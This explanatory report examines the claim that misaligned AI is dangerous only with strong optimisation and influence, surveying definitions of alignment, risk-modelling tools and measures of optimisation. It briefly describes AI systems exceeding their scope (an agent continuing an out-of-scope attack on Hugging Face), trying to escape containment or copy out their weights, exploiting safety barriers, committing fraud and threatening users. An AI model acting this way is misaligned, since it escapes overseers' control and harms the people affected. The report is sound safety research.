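# Are Misaligned AI Systems Dangerous Without Influence on the World or Optimisation?

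## The claim that danger needs misalignment, optimisation and influence

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what the people responsible for them want. A misaligned system has aims, or produces behaviour, that conflict with what those people want, and many alignment researchers worry that such a system could one day cause a catastrophe. Plenty of software already does the wrong thing, but nearly all of it is harmless. In 2022 the researcher Chin Ze Shen proposed three conditions to distinguish the dangerous cases. On this account, an AI causes a catastrophe only if it is misaligned, optimises strongly (it reliably steers things towards a small set of outcomes) and has influence (its outputs can make a difference to the world). A misaligned AI that lacks either strong optimisation or influence would therefore do no great harm.

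### Models, training and agents

Most current AI systems are machine-learning models. A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe such systems as "grown" from data and computing power, and point out that developers therefore lack a complete blueprint of the internal logic. A model can learn a rule that fits every training example but differs from the one its developers intended.

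Training is a search for good parameters, but that doesn't settle whether the finished model searches when it runs. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, in which each layer of arithmetic is applied once. An image classifier, which labels a photograph "cat" or "dog", needs one forward pass per photograph. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, predicts the next fragment of a text. Each pass produces one fragment, which the program adds to the text before running the next pass on the longer text.

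An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals and can carry them out. A language model that only returns text to a reader barely counts as an agent, if at all. The same model is much closer to being an agent once a developer connects it to a web browser and an email account and lets it work through many steps unattended.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a later paper by the same author (Chin, 2025), uses "catastrophe" to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. A catastrophe from a misaligned AI is harm on that scale caused by the system's own conduct, rather than by a person using the system as a weapon.

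The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its owners wanted a productive factory. But the AI can make more paperclips from the whole planet than from a warehouse of wire, and people might interfere, so a sufficiently capable maximiser takes over the world and turns everything in it, including humans, into paperclips. It does this without malice or malfunction. The example was gaining popularity around 2014, the year of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

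All three of Chin's conditions are present in the story. The goal is wrong, the machine pushes towards it extremely hard, and it can affect the world through factories, money or people who do as it asks. The same maximiser would make no paperclips if it were sealed inside a computer whose output nobody ever read. It would also make none if it were in charge of the factories but its wrong goal sat in a file that no process acted on.

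### The 2022 claim and its limits

The general version of this reasoning is in *Embedding safety in ML development*, a post listed under Chin's name on the AI Alignment Forum's page for *Refine*, a three-month incubator for people with new ideas about alignment. The company Conjecture hosted Refine from August to October 2022, and Chin was one of five participants. Chin wrote the post for people who build machine-learning models and said that none of it was new. Chin mainly arranged existing ideas, many of them from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, a research agenda on making models withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering models and reducing the dangers of deploying them.

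The claim has a simple logical form. Write M for misalignment, O for optimisation, I for influence, and C for a catastrophe of the relevant kind. Then:

C → (M and O and I)

Equivalently, if any one of M, O and I is absent, C does not happen. Chin evidently means that one missing ingredient is enough, since each kind of AI Chin goes on to describe lacks just one, although the phrase "without any of the above ingredients" could also mean that all three have to be missing. The claim does not imply that C happens whenever all three are present. A system with all three may still do no great damage, because it is too weak or because someone switches it off in time. Chin concludes that, while nobody has solved alignment, developers could in theory make AI safe by completely eliminating either optimisation or influence.

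Chin names the kinds of AI that lack just one of the three factors. An *aligned* AI has strong optimisation and high influence and does exactly what people want, which could lead to utopia. A *dormant* AI is misaligned and has a lot of influence but is not trying to do anything. Chin compares it to a deactivated nuclear bomb. The comparison also fits in a way Chin does not mention, since a deactivated bomb is safe only until somebody arms it. A *sponge* is misaligned and has strong optimisation power but no influence, so it does nothing in the real world. Chin regarded most of the powerful AI systems of 2022 as sponges "for now". Chin's examples were AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that turns a written description into a picture. Chin does not name some other combinations of the three factors.

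Chin limits the claim in several ways. "Safety" means being safe for now, which is a much weaker condition than the future going well. The claim covers only misaligned AI, and excludes both people misusing AI and multipolar failures, where the harm comes from many actors or systems at once. It also assumes a scenario in which the first dangerous AI is mostly a scaled-up version of present machine learning. That AI might be fairly weak but still able to do a lot of damage that ordinary precautions would have prevented. Chin thought such precautions were worth taking, while acknowledging that none of them would work against a strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.

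Chin's claim is also restricted to catastrophes from a misaligned "agentic" AI. Since Chin says that optimisation and influence together loosely amount to agency, this restriction makes part of the claim true by definition. If an agent is any system that has both, then a system that lacks one of them is not an agent and cannot cause an agent's catastrophe, whatever else it may do. Suppose hospitals everywhere follow the advice of a model that pursues no goal, and the advice is wrong in the same way each time. That case would not refute the claim, because it falls outside the claim's scope.

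The corollary, that removing optimisation or influence is *sufficient to ensure safety*, is a stronger claim, and it can be false. It is a claim about what the remaining system will do to people, whether or not that system is an agent. It is also the claim a developer would rely on when deciding whether a model is fit to release.

Chin did not expect anyone to meet the condition. Complete elimination is "probably impossible in practice", because weak AIs are less useful and developers will keep building strong ones. The same surely holds for influence, since a system whose outputs affect nothing is useless to anyone who pays for it. The post's practical advice is therefore more modest than its theory, and is that developers should hinder both optimisation and influence and record what they did.

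### Three meanings of "sponge"

The word "sponge" had entered the discussion a few months earlier, with a different meaning. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list published that June of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, remarked that anyone who merely wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge. He meant the thing beside the sink. A sponge is "very passively safe": it is too weak to do harm, and no safeguard has to work for it to stay that way. His contrast is with a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain certain properties of its design. (The remark was a jibe. Yudkowsky's point was that a harmless object does nothing about the dangerous systems other people build.)

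Tamsin Leake, another of the five participants in Refine, borrowed the word "sponge" from Yudkowsky and applied it to software. Leake used "sponge coordination" to mean getting everyone who works on AI, by consent or by regulation, to build only systems that are weak and safe like a sponge. Leake thought this would be extremely hard to achieve. These sponges are real AI systems and may even earn money, but they are safe because they are weak.

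Chin uses "sponge" in nearly the opposite sense, for a system that has strong optimisation by definition and owes whatever safety it has to isolation. A kitchen sponge would not qualify. Connecting a kitchen sponge to the internet would do nothing, and connecting a weak AI system would probably do little harm, but connecting a misaligned strong optimiser would remove the only protection against it. We can therefore infer very little about Chin's sponges from evidence that weak systems are harmless. The meanings are easily confused, as with DALL-E. Leake mentions it alongside a sponge as safe in the same way, while Chin lists its successor as a system with a lot of optimisation power but no influence.

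Chin switches between these meanings of "sponge" when discussing image classifiers such as Inception v3. Chin writes that a classifier that does a single forward pass does not seem to do any optimisation and by itself has no influence over its environment, then concludes that classifiers can generally count as sponges until someone builds them into more powerful systems. But the definition requires a sponge to have a lot of optimisation power, so classifiers are sponges only in the sense that Yudkowsky and Leake had in mind.

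Chin's stated reason for calling AlphaGo Zero and DALL-E 2 sponges is that they neither construct models of the world nor have physical control over things in it. The lack of physical control is at least a lack of direct influence, which is roughly what the definition requires. Lacking a world model is different from lacking influence. A world model is an internal picture of how things outside the system work, and a system would need one to plan changes to those things. AlphaGo Zero searches hard, but only among moves on a Go board. Even with a robot arm and a bank account, it would have no means of aiming at anything beyond the board. Its harmlessness therefore does not seem to depend on its isolation. Chin also does not explain in what sense DALL-E 2 performs strong optimisation when it produces a picture from a caption.

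This weakens the examples as evidence. An example showing that isolation makes a strong optimiser safe would need a system that could plan effectively in the real world but does no harm because it cannot act there. Both of Chin's cases instead involve systems with no grasp of the outside world, so they show only that such systems tend to leave it alone, which few people would dispute.

Dormancy has a similar difficulty. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, plays games, captions images, chats, and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Chin thought it did not yet seem to be an optimiser, though it directly controlled the arm, and gave it no label. If Gato were misaligned, "dormant" would be the closest label. But its ability to stack blocks conflicts with Chin's account of a dormant system as one that does more or less nothing.

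### The bow-tie diagram

Chin set the three factors out in a bow tie, a diagram that engineers in oil and gas, chemicals, aviation and other industries use to show how an accident could happen and what could prevent it or limit the harm. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *The bowtie model for assessing risk* defines a hazard as something in or around an activity that could cause harm, and the top event, the knot of the bow tie, as the loss of control over that hazard. Threats, the possible direct causes of the top event, go on the left, and consequences go on the right. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, also describes two sets of barriers: prevention barriers, which stop a threat from leading to the top event, and mitigation barriers, which limit the damage afterwards. If driving is the hazard and losing control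 of the car is the top event, then a burst tyre is a threat, regular tyre checks are a prevention barrier, and a seat belt is a mitigation barrier.

In Chin's version, misalignment is the hazard, and optimisation and influence are the threats. Chin lists barriers against optimisation, such as caps on computing power and goals that a system can fully achieve, after which it stops. Barriers against influence include confining the system to a closed environment and not deploying it. The right-hand side lists measures for use after something has gone wrong, including an off switch and a way to change the system's goals once it is in use. Chin notes how nearly every entry can fail.

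The diagram fits the claim badly in one respect. BowTiePro, a vendor of software for drawing bow ties, instructs its users that each threat should be able to cause the top event independently. A burst tyre needs no help from an icy road. Chin's threats are different, since the whole idea is that optimisation without influence, or influence without optimisation, leads nowhere. Another standard tool would have expressed this better. In a fault tree, as Touzet and colleagues explain, analysts work backwards from the top event through AND and OR gates and look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that bring the event about. If Chin is right, the tree for a catastrophe from a misaligned agent has a single AND gate and one cut set with three members:

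{misalignment, optimisation, influence}

The choice of gate determines how much a developer has to block. Under an OR gate, the developer has to block every threat, because blocking influence alone would leave the threat from optimisation. Chin's theory calls for an AND gate, under which completely blocking one threat is enough. The advice to work against both influence and optimisation still makes sense, because nobody can block either one completely.

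Chin also borrows James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model from industrial safety to describe incomplete barriers. Each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, they would together let through one accident in a thousand. But the failures are often not independent. The CCPS and EI handbook warns of common-mode failures, where one cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, weakens several barriers together. A strong optimiser with a reason to get past its barriers would be a worse common cause, since it could look for a route where the holes line up. Chin concedes that there is no reason to believe that extremely powerful AIs could not exploit the loopholes. Multiplying the failure rates is therefore most reliable for weak systems, although they have the least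 need for it.

Chin also worried that a bow tie assumes a simple linear chain of causes, whereas real accidents tend to arise from complex systems. CCPS and EI reject this common reading and argue that the method is neutral about how accidents happen. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, recommends bow ties to AI developers for events such as a model copying itself during or right after training, but cautions that the method is prone to over-simplification. In a comment on an engineering safety textbook, posted under the username zeshen, Chin wrote that most concepts from the field seem not to apply to alignment, partly because engineers manage safety by imposing constraints and an AGI would probably not stay within them.

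People who draw bow-tie diagrams for AI also disagree about where each factor belongs. In the diagram by Touzet and colleagues, the central event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while that serves some other aim, is among the causes on the left, next to rapid self-improvement. Chin had also changed the labels by 2025. In the later paper's account of a sudden loss of control, the hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, and misalignment is only part of the explanation of how such an AI could cause human extinction. Chin admits that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. The three-factor claim survives the change, because the output of an AND gate doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, but the advice changes. If misalignment is the hazard, the first thing to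 attempt is correcting the system's aims, whereas Chin's main recommendation when capability is the hazard is to halt development before models become dangerously good at automating AI research.

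## What makes a system misaligned

Chin's dormant AI is misaligned but is not trying to do anything. Whether such a system can exist depends on what "misaligned" means, and Chin does not define the word. It could mean pursuing a wrong goal, which would rule out a system that pursues nothing, or producing wrong outputs, which would include a broken thermostat. The post's main example is an image classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs and then fails on cats it has never seen, perhaps because it relied on features that only happened to be present in its training pictures. Chin doubts that such classifiers optimise at all, so the fault can hardly be a wrong goal of the kind a paperclip maximiser has.

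### Intent, impact and practical alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined what is now called *intent alignment*: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An aligned AI may even build an unaligned one by accident.

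Intent alignment also doesn't depend on whether an AI has the opportunity to cause harm, so a hostile AI in a perfect box is still unaligned. Christiano regards locking an AI in a secure box as a way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, whereas alignment means avoiding that difference.

Christiano thinks it may be meaningless to ask whether a very weak system is aligned, such as an assistant that can't recognise or communicate with its operator. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano left out this caveat and said that a system is misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want. Read literally, that definition counts every rock as misaligned. The earlier caveat avoids this odd result, and Christiano probably still held it.

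The definition is hard to apply, and Christiano calls it extremely imprecise. Nobody has a settled method for determining an AI system's motives. They may differ from what its training rewarded, just as humans do not generally set out to maximise reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls an agent *impact aligned* if it takes no action that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Hubinger splits this into two requirements. The first is that the goal revealed by the agent's behaviour would lead to no bad actions if the agent pursued it without mistakes. Hubinger calls this "intent alignment", a term Christiano defines differently. The second is that the agent pursues that goal competently, even in unfamiliar conditions. In a critical review under the post, a reviewer questions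 whether the two requirements are enough, giving the example of an AI researcher with good goals who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. It is unclear which requirement the researcher fails. The example is not a problem for Christiano's definition, which guarantees nothing about results.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also looks at conduct, but counts it as *misaligned behaviour* only if it is unintended and arises from problems with the system's objectives. If an AI is trying to make money on the stock market and loses money because of a bad forecast, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target, not a nuclear plant melting down.

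Carlsmith then separates what a system would do from what it will do. Let P be the set of all inputs that the laws of physics allow the system to receive, and R the smaller set that it will in fact receive. Then:

- A system is *fully aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input in P.
- A system is *practically aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input in R.

Since R lies inside P, full alignment implies practical alignment, but a system can be practically aligned merely because the wrong input never arrives.

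Carlsmith's main concern is narrower still. An AI that runs an electrical grid might, because of flawed objectives, cut off one of two towns during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the AI is not trying to gain power or resist correction. Carlsmith therefore defines power-seeking alignment (*PS-alignment*), which requires only that a system makes no misaligned attempt to gain or keep power. Practical PS-alignment applies this test to the inputs in R. Carlsmith expects the distinction to matter less for advanced agents. Power helps with almost any goal, so an agent that understands its situation and plans in pursuit of a bad objective will by default have a reason to seek power.

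### Four cases

The definitions differ on whether a system is misaligned, even in simple examples. The language model in the last row of the table has the goal of harming people, but it runs on a computer with no network connection and nobody reads its output.

| System | Intent alignment | Impact alignment | Practical PS-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | Neither aligned nor misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
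| An image classifier that mislabels pictures | Probably neither | Depends on how people use the labels | Aligned |
| AlphaGo Zero | Aligned, or neither on a strict reading | Aligned | Aligned |
| A hostile language model on a disconnected computer | Misaligned | Aligned | Depends on its inputs |

The rock passes Hubinger's and Carlsmith's tests trivially, because it does nothing. (Strictly speaking, Hubinger's definition is about agents and doesn't apply to rocks.)

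Whether the classifier is impact aligned depends on how its customer uses it, since a wrong label that is harmless in a photo album could kill someone in a self-driving car. We need a looser definition to call the classifier misaligned in every use. Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe one called "task reliability", in which aligning a system just means making it better at its tasks. Chin's cat example fits this definition best. But the definition counts nearly every imperfect program as misaligned, so it does little to distinguish the dangerous ones.

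AlphaGo Zero tries to win at Go, which is what DeepMind built it to do. Carlsmith notes that the designers of its predecessor, AlphaGo, did not foresee every move but still intended the high-quality play. Christiano's wording is stricter because it requires a system to aim at doing *what its operator wants*, rather than at a goal the operator happens to share, and AlphaGo Zero has no concept of an operator. Even so, none of the three definitions makes it misaligned. This is a further problem for Chin's use of AlphaGo Zero as an example of a sponge, because a sponge is misaligned by definition. The program's good record is no evidence of how well isolation contains misalignment, because the program was not misaligned.

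The disconnected language model is the case that matters most for Chin's claim. It is misaligned under Christiano's definition because of what it is trying to do. Under impact alignment it counts as aligned, at least if we judge actions by their effects. Under Carlsmith's definition, the result depends on the prompts. The model is practically PS-aligned if every prompt asks it to translate a recipe and it does so, but not if one of them leads it to look for a way out of the machine. Even a hopeless attempt would count, because the definition concerns efforts, not success. Carlsmith says practical alignment is ultimately what we care about, but also regards it as a red flag if a system would seize power in any physically possible circumstances.

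Impact alignment is therefore unsuitable for testing the three-factor claim. Under this definition a harmless system cannot be misaligned, which rules out Chin's sponges and dormant systems. Connecting a network cable could also make an aligned model misaligned without changing any of its parameters. The definition is reasonable for Hubinger's purpose, which was to name the result that alignment research should achieve. But testing whether isolation makes a misaligned system safe requires a definition under which the system is still misaligned after it is isolated.

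Carlsmith's distinction between full and practical alignment helps make sense of dormancy. A model that would pursue a harmful goal if it received a certain instruction has a defect that a rock lacks, even if the instruction never comes and the model isn't trying to do anything. Carlsmith limits such hypotheticals to changes in the model's inputs, meaning information that arrives through the channels the designers intended. Rewriting the model's parameters does not count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. Without such a limit, every model would be misaligned, since somebody could overwrite its parameters with hostile ones.

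### Mistakes, misuse and structural risk

Misalignment is only one way in which AI could cause severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper setting out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguish four:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
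- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

Misalignment and misuse can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the company, which would involve both.

Whether a harmful output counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the system produced it "knowingly", a term Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system "knows" the reason for its harmful output if that reason is intrinsic, meaning present in the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in circumstances the system had no information about. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it was unaware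 that the line needed maintenance. Carlsmith's grid controller is misaligned because it cuts off a town for an intrinsic reason, its flawed objectives.

Because this sense of knowing is so broad, misalignment includes cases that Christiano would probably leave out. Shah and colleagues count lending software that is biased against minority applicants. They also describe a trading system that is rewarded for making money and penalised only when it is caught trading on inside information. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its fraud was legitimate, and it would still be misaligned. The term is also used broadly in industry. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly. In Christiano's terms, an honest misreading would be a mistake rather than misalignment.

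A case from 2026 is easier to classify. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the agents should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. The agent carried on despite knowing the attack was out of scope, so this was not merely a mistake.

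Of these four, Chin's claim covers only misalignment. It excludes misuse and also multipolar failures, which would mostly count as structural risks here. Chin doesn't discuss mistakes as a category. The cat classifier example suggests that Chin would count an error as misalignment if it came from something the system learned, but probably not if it came from a lack of information. Either way, the claim is restricted to "agentic" AI, which excludes most harm from plain malfunction.

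Excluding misuse matters because misuse can become easier as alignment improves. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that a would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with an AGI that doesn't reliably act on the dictator's goals. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Removing misalignment would therefore prevent the catastrophes in Chin's claim, but a powerful system could still cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its operator asks, and perhaps would be more likely to.

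Whether a system is misaligned also depends on whose wishes count. An AI that helps a burglar follows its user's wishes but goes against its developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows for this by defining misalignment relative to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

### Aims, tendencies and opportunity

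Großmann argues that harmful outcomes alone can't establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, with its developers' full approval. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, a test based on outcomes would classify that AI as misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it had changed. Großmann proposes setting the intended target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time.

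The definition by Shah and colleagues fits an isolated system slightly awkwardly, because it mentions causing harm and an isolated system causes none. But they also describe misalignment as a property of the system itself rather than of its deployment. Their second line of defence consists of measures, such as monitoring and access control, that should prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. Those measures would make no sense if a harmless model were aligned by definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise refers to a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. Its example is a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. The chatbot was misaligned because nobody intended such outputs, whether or not it could have carried out the threats.

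The three-factor claim needs such a definition, so this report calls a system misaligned if its aims, or the tendencies it acquired in training, conflict with what the people responsible for it want, even if it has no opportunity to act on them. The hostile model on the disconnected computer is misaligned in its aims. A classifier that has learned the wrong features has no aims, so it is misaligned only in its tendencies. The rock has neither aims nor trained tendencies, so it is not misaligned. A dormant system can also be misaligned if it has a harmful aim or tendency that nothing has yet triggered.

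This definition makes misalignment harder to observe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, and that alignment research therefore deals with behaviour in practice. Behavioural tests can reveal a bad tendency if they include an input that triggers it. Otherwise, a dormant misaligned system will pass the same tests as an aligned one.

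## What counts as optimisation and how its strength is measured

Chin's classification depends on distinguishing systems that optimise from those that do not. Chin judged informally that AlphaGo Zero and DALL-E 2 had a lot of optimisation power, and doubted that an image classifier had any. Alignment researchers use several definitions of optimisation, which give different results for such cases. Some are based on how unlikely a result is, some on whether a system keeps heading for the same result when disturbed, and some on whether it searches through options internally.

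### Results, tendencies and internal search

The best-known measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by how much the system prefers it. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. If this share is p, then:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂(p)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, four of them tied for best, and the system reaches one of those four. Then p is 4/1,024, or 1/256, which counts as 8 bits of optimisation. If only one outcome were best, reaching it would count as 10 bits, because each halving of p adds one bit.

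The measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimising. In the example, the baseline made all 1,024 outcomes equally likely. If one of the best four would have happened half the time anyway, the same result counts as only 1 bit. If the system actually ranks those four as tied for worst, it counts as 0 bits. For most real systems we know neither the ordering nor the baseline exactly, and Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for real problems.

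Any outcome can look like the result of powerful optimisation if the preference ordering is chosen afterwards. If a coin is flipped 30 times, a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence would have achieved 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky proposes attributing a goal only when stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what happens. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description.

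Commenters on the post found other problems. The measure ignores how many attempts a system made, so a lucky first guess scores the same as a search through a trillion options. One commenter noted that even an unlikely result can be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that none is there, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times. Another asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people also reach unlikely goals. The bit count mixes a system's skill with its resources, which matters for Chin's scheme because it treats optimisation and influence as separate factors.

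Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines optimisation by a physical tendency. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, despite disturbances along the way. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls in motion have no such tendency, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

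On this definition, a system is stronger if it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimising system because a fence would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over fences makes the combined system stronger. Flint's definition doesn't require a mind, or even a part that does the optimising. A tree counts because it will grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. The category is therefore very broad, and most of its members are no threat to anyone.

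Hubinger and colleagues defined optimisers more narrowly in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In the passage that Abram Demski quotes in *Selection vs Control* (2019), they call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser then depends on the algorithm it runs, and observing its behaviour is not enough to tell.

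Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives one reason to look inside a system when judging whether it optimises. A bottle cap is just a rigid object that somebody optimised to hold water in, and it does no optimising itself. Yet it would count as an optimiser of water retention if optimising a quantity only meant making it much higher than it would be without the system, since a bottle keeps far more water with its cap than without it.

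Filan concedes that the bottle cap is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's account, since it is simpler to describe a cap as a rigid object than as something with a goal. Filan's liver is a harder case. It is complicated, and without it Filan would earn nothing, yet it is not optimising Filan's bank balance. Flint replies that the bottle cap does not count as optimising because water that gets outside has no tendency to go back in, and that asking which part of a working person does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

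The test also misses some optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan gives cases of optimisers that make no difference to the result. If a chess program had an equally good backup that took over when it crashed, removing the first program would not change who wins, but that program would still be searching for good moves.

Like the bottle cap, a trained model is not an optimiser merely because optimisation produced it. But Filan worried that a programmer might train a controller without realising that it optimises. The controller might choose actions by some measure that had so far closely matched the reward and later diverged from it.

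### Selection and control

Demski thinks the word "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. In *selection*, a process can try any option, see how good it is and try again, and only the final choice counts. Training a neural network is an example. In *control*, a process acts as it goes along and gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path and can't go back to compare it with others.

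Optimisation is much easier to measure in selection, where the options and the scoring rule can be inspected, than in a control system such as a guided missile. To measure a missile's optimisation, somebody has to decide what would have happened otherwise. The target may also not be written down anywhere in the controller, in which case an observer has to infer it from the missile's behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control. Demski suspects that guided missiles steer by fixed formulae, and if so, they are not optimisers under this definition. Demski also warns that a powerful controller could be severely misaligned even without internal search, although it would not plan a betrayal step by step.

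Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a game, in which every move matters, by selecting among moves that it tries out in its own model of the board. Its strength as a selector depends on how good the moves it finds in the model are, while its strength as a controller depends on its results in the actual game. Given this distinction, Chin's sponge is most clearly read as a system that selects powerfully among options in some internal space but controls nothing outside it.

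### Scoring goal-directedness

Recent work tries to turn Yudkowsky's condition, that talk of a goal should help describe what happens, into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They do not assume that it pursues the goal well. For each level of competence, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, and then use whichever level predicts the system best. For one choice among n options, the score is:

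average log-probability of the actual choices under the best such prediction − log(1/n)

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the mouse wanting cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit expressed in natural logarithms. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the measure counts reliably avoiding the cheese as well as reliably reaching it.

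MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. The score for the intended goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it, for the same reason that it counts for fewer bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

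A system also provably scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A sponge therefore has no goal-directedness towards the outside world by this measure, however hard it searches. We can call it a strong optimiser only if we look at the search itself, or ask what it would do if it had some influence.

The score depends heavily on what we measure. If we allow sufficiently contrived goals, any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. Conversely, a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable.

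In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) give a model a goal and score how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it. They estimate those abilities from subtasks, so a weak model can still score well if it makes full use of the abilities it has. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not use their abilities fully, especially when gathering information. The score is closer to a measure of diligence, and it does not reveal whether a model has a goal that nobody gave it. Xu and Rivera proposed another measure in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) and described their work as quite preliminary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

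Behaviour can also mislead because a system may pursue a goal competently while relying on a false picture of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on mazes written out as text. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information out of a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map the model was using. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the errors therefore seemed to come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

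The same agent was also drawn to objects irrelevant to its task. In a maze with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from games that keys mean progress. Giving a model a goal in a prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that it pursues only that goal.

### Classifiers, Go programs and simulated characters

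A bit count alone does not show that a system is optimising. An image classifier that picks the only correct label out of 1,024 scores 10 bits compared with random guessing. But it would not restore the label if somebody changed it afterwards, and Flint cites a face-recognition network that processes each image in one pass as an AI system that does not optimise. The classifier probably doesn't search internally either. Its 10 bits mostly reflect optimisation that happened during training.

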